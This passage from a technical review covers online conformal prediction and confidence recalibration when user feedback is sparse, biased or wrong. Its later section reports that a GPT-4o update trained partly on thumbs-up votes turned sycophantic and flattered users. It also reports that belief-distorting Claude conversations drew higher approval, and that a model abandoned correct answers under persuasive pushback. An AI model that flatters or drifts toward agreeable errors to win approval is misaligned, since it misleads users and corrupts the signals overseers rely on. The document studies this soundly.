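Most users do not rate most answers. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) adapts the update of Gibbs and Candès to missing feedback. It leaves the working level unchanged when no outcome arrives, and otherwise divides the step by the chance of observing one. If that chance is 10%, each observed outcome moves the level ten times as far. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, divide the step in the same way but also use prior knowledge of the scores. Their bound on the coverage error gets worse as the chance of feedback falls. They tested the method on indoor positioning, with simulated feedback in 10% to 50% of rounds depending on the building.

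Dividing ratings by the chance of feedback works only if that chance is known and does not depend on whether the answer was right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and users rate 5% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Thumbs-down ratings then make up 31% of all ratings (0.02/0.065), although only 10% of answers are wrong. Dividing every rating by the overall response rate of 6.5% leaves that share unchanged.

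A developer can avoid this bias by choosing at random which answers to check. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a system that either gives a prediction set and never learns the right answer, or passes the question to an expert who supplies it. With T questions, passing on a share T^(−1/3) of them limits the expected loss of coverage to the same order. For a million questions, 100 thresholds and a coverage parameter of 90%, their regret bound implies about 10,000 expert answers and expected coverage of at least 84.7%, counting every question passed on as a miss. The bound assumes that the questions do not change in response to the system's behaviour. The experiments included adversarially rewritten safety prompts, with labels from existing datasets.

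In other systems, the user picks the right answer from a list, so the system receives the label only if the list contains it. Earlier methods for this kind of feedback assumed independent draws from one distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extends them to data streams that change arbitrarily.

Feedback can also be wrong. Online updates bring the *reported* miss rate to 10%, so the true rate depends on which reports are false:

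- If 5% of all reports are false, whatever the outcome, the true miss rate settles at 5.6%, and the sets are larger than necessary.
- If 10% are false, the false reports alone account for all the permitted misses, and the sets grow until they contain every answer.
- If users overlook half the misses and make no other mistakes, the true miss rate is 20%.

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) prove a bound on this error in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*. One term in the bound is the difference between the number of successes reported as misses and the number of misses reported as successes, divided by T. More data does not remove this term if one kind of false report stays more common.

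Two remedies address false feedback from users. The first ignores feedback on sets that contain every answer or none, since a full set always includes the correct answer and an empty set never does. The second uses such sets to measure how often reports are false. In a test on CIFAR-100, the system began with 45 full sets and 5 empty ones, and counted the false reports to estimate their rate p. It then replaced each later report r, equal to 1 for a miss and 0 for a success, with (r − p)/(1 − 2p), which equals the true value on average. This kept coverage close to 90%, while the standard update pushed it towards 100%.

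That test simulated false reports and made them equally likely for misses and successes. Users probably recognize a right answer more easily than they notice a plausible wrong one. Their reactions to an empty set or a list of every answer would reveal little about how often they overlook plausible wrong answers.

### Approval and correctness

Even if every user rates answers honestly, the ratings may measure something other than correctness. Suppose answers with a certain score are right 60% of the time, and users approve of 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The approval rate is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.73. A recalibration map fitted to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives these answers a confidence of 0.73, which matches the approval rate but is 13 percentage points too high for correctness, and collecting more ratings will not correct the error.

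Differences between users add to the problem. If half the users are experts who approve of only 10% of wrong answers and the other half are novices who approve of 70%, the overall approval rate is still 0.73, but it is 0.61 among experts and 0.85 among novices. If more novices join, the fitted confidence rises even though the model is no more accurate.

Evidence from deployed models suggests that approval can favour agreeable errors. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in training. OpenAI notes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal,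 and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Tests with a small number of users had looked positive, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much of the effect came from the votes.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined feedback that users of Anthropic's Claude submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. Some of the conversations could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example because the model confirmed a persecution narrative. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs. The study did not check the accuracy of individual answers, so it does not show how often users approved of wrong ones.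 Neither OpenAI nor Sharma and colleagues used the votes to recalibrate confidence scores.

A user's reply can also change the model's answer and the confidence that a recalibration map is meant to correct. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B factual questions and then challenged its answers with persuasive replies from a prepared set. Between the first and second answers, ECE rose by 20, 14 and 10 percentage points on three datasets. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence increased, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A small network trained on correctness labels from both turns reduced the second-turn ECE on TriviaQA from 26.4% to 2.3%. The users were simulated, but the result suggests that a map fitted on first answers should be checked before it is applied to later ones.

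Written comments may be more informative than votes. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions that models made with and without feedback from real conversations. Feedback increased the rate at which revisions resolved the problem by 16% to 27%. When a model could not fix an answer without feedback, a language model judge often failed to recognize the corrected version. Feedback simulated by a language model, as in the tests of ExAUL, may therefore miss errors that real users notice, in addition to lacking their biases.

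With enough audited answers, a developer can estimate accuracy from the approval rate. If audits show that users approve of 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, an approval rate of 0.73 implies an accuracy of (0.73 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) = 0.60. But estimating the approval rate for wrong answers to within 5 points takes about 370 wrong answers, which means auditing more than 900 answers if 40% of them are wrong. That rate may also differ between confidence scores and groups of users. With that many correctness labels, the developer could fit the recalibration map on them directly and use the votes to decide when to audit again.
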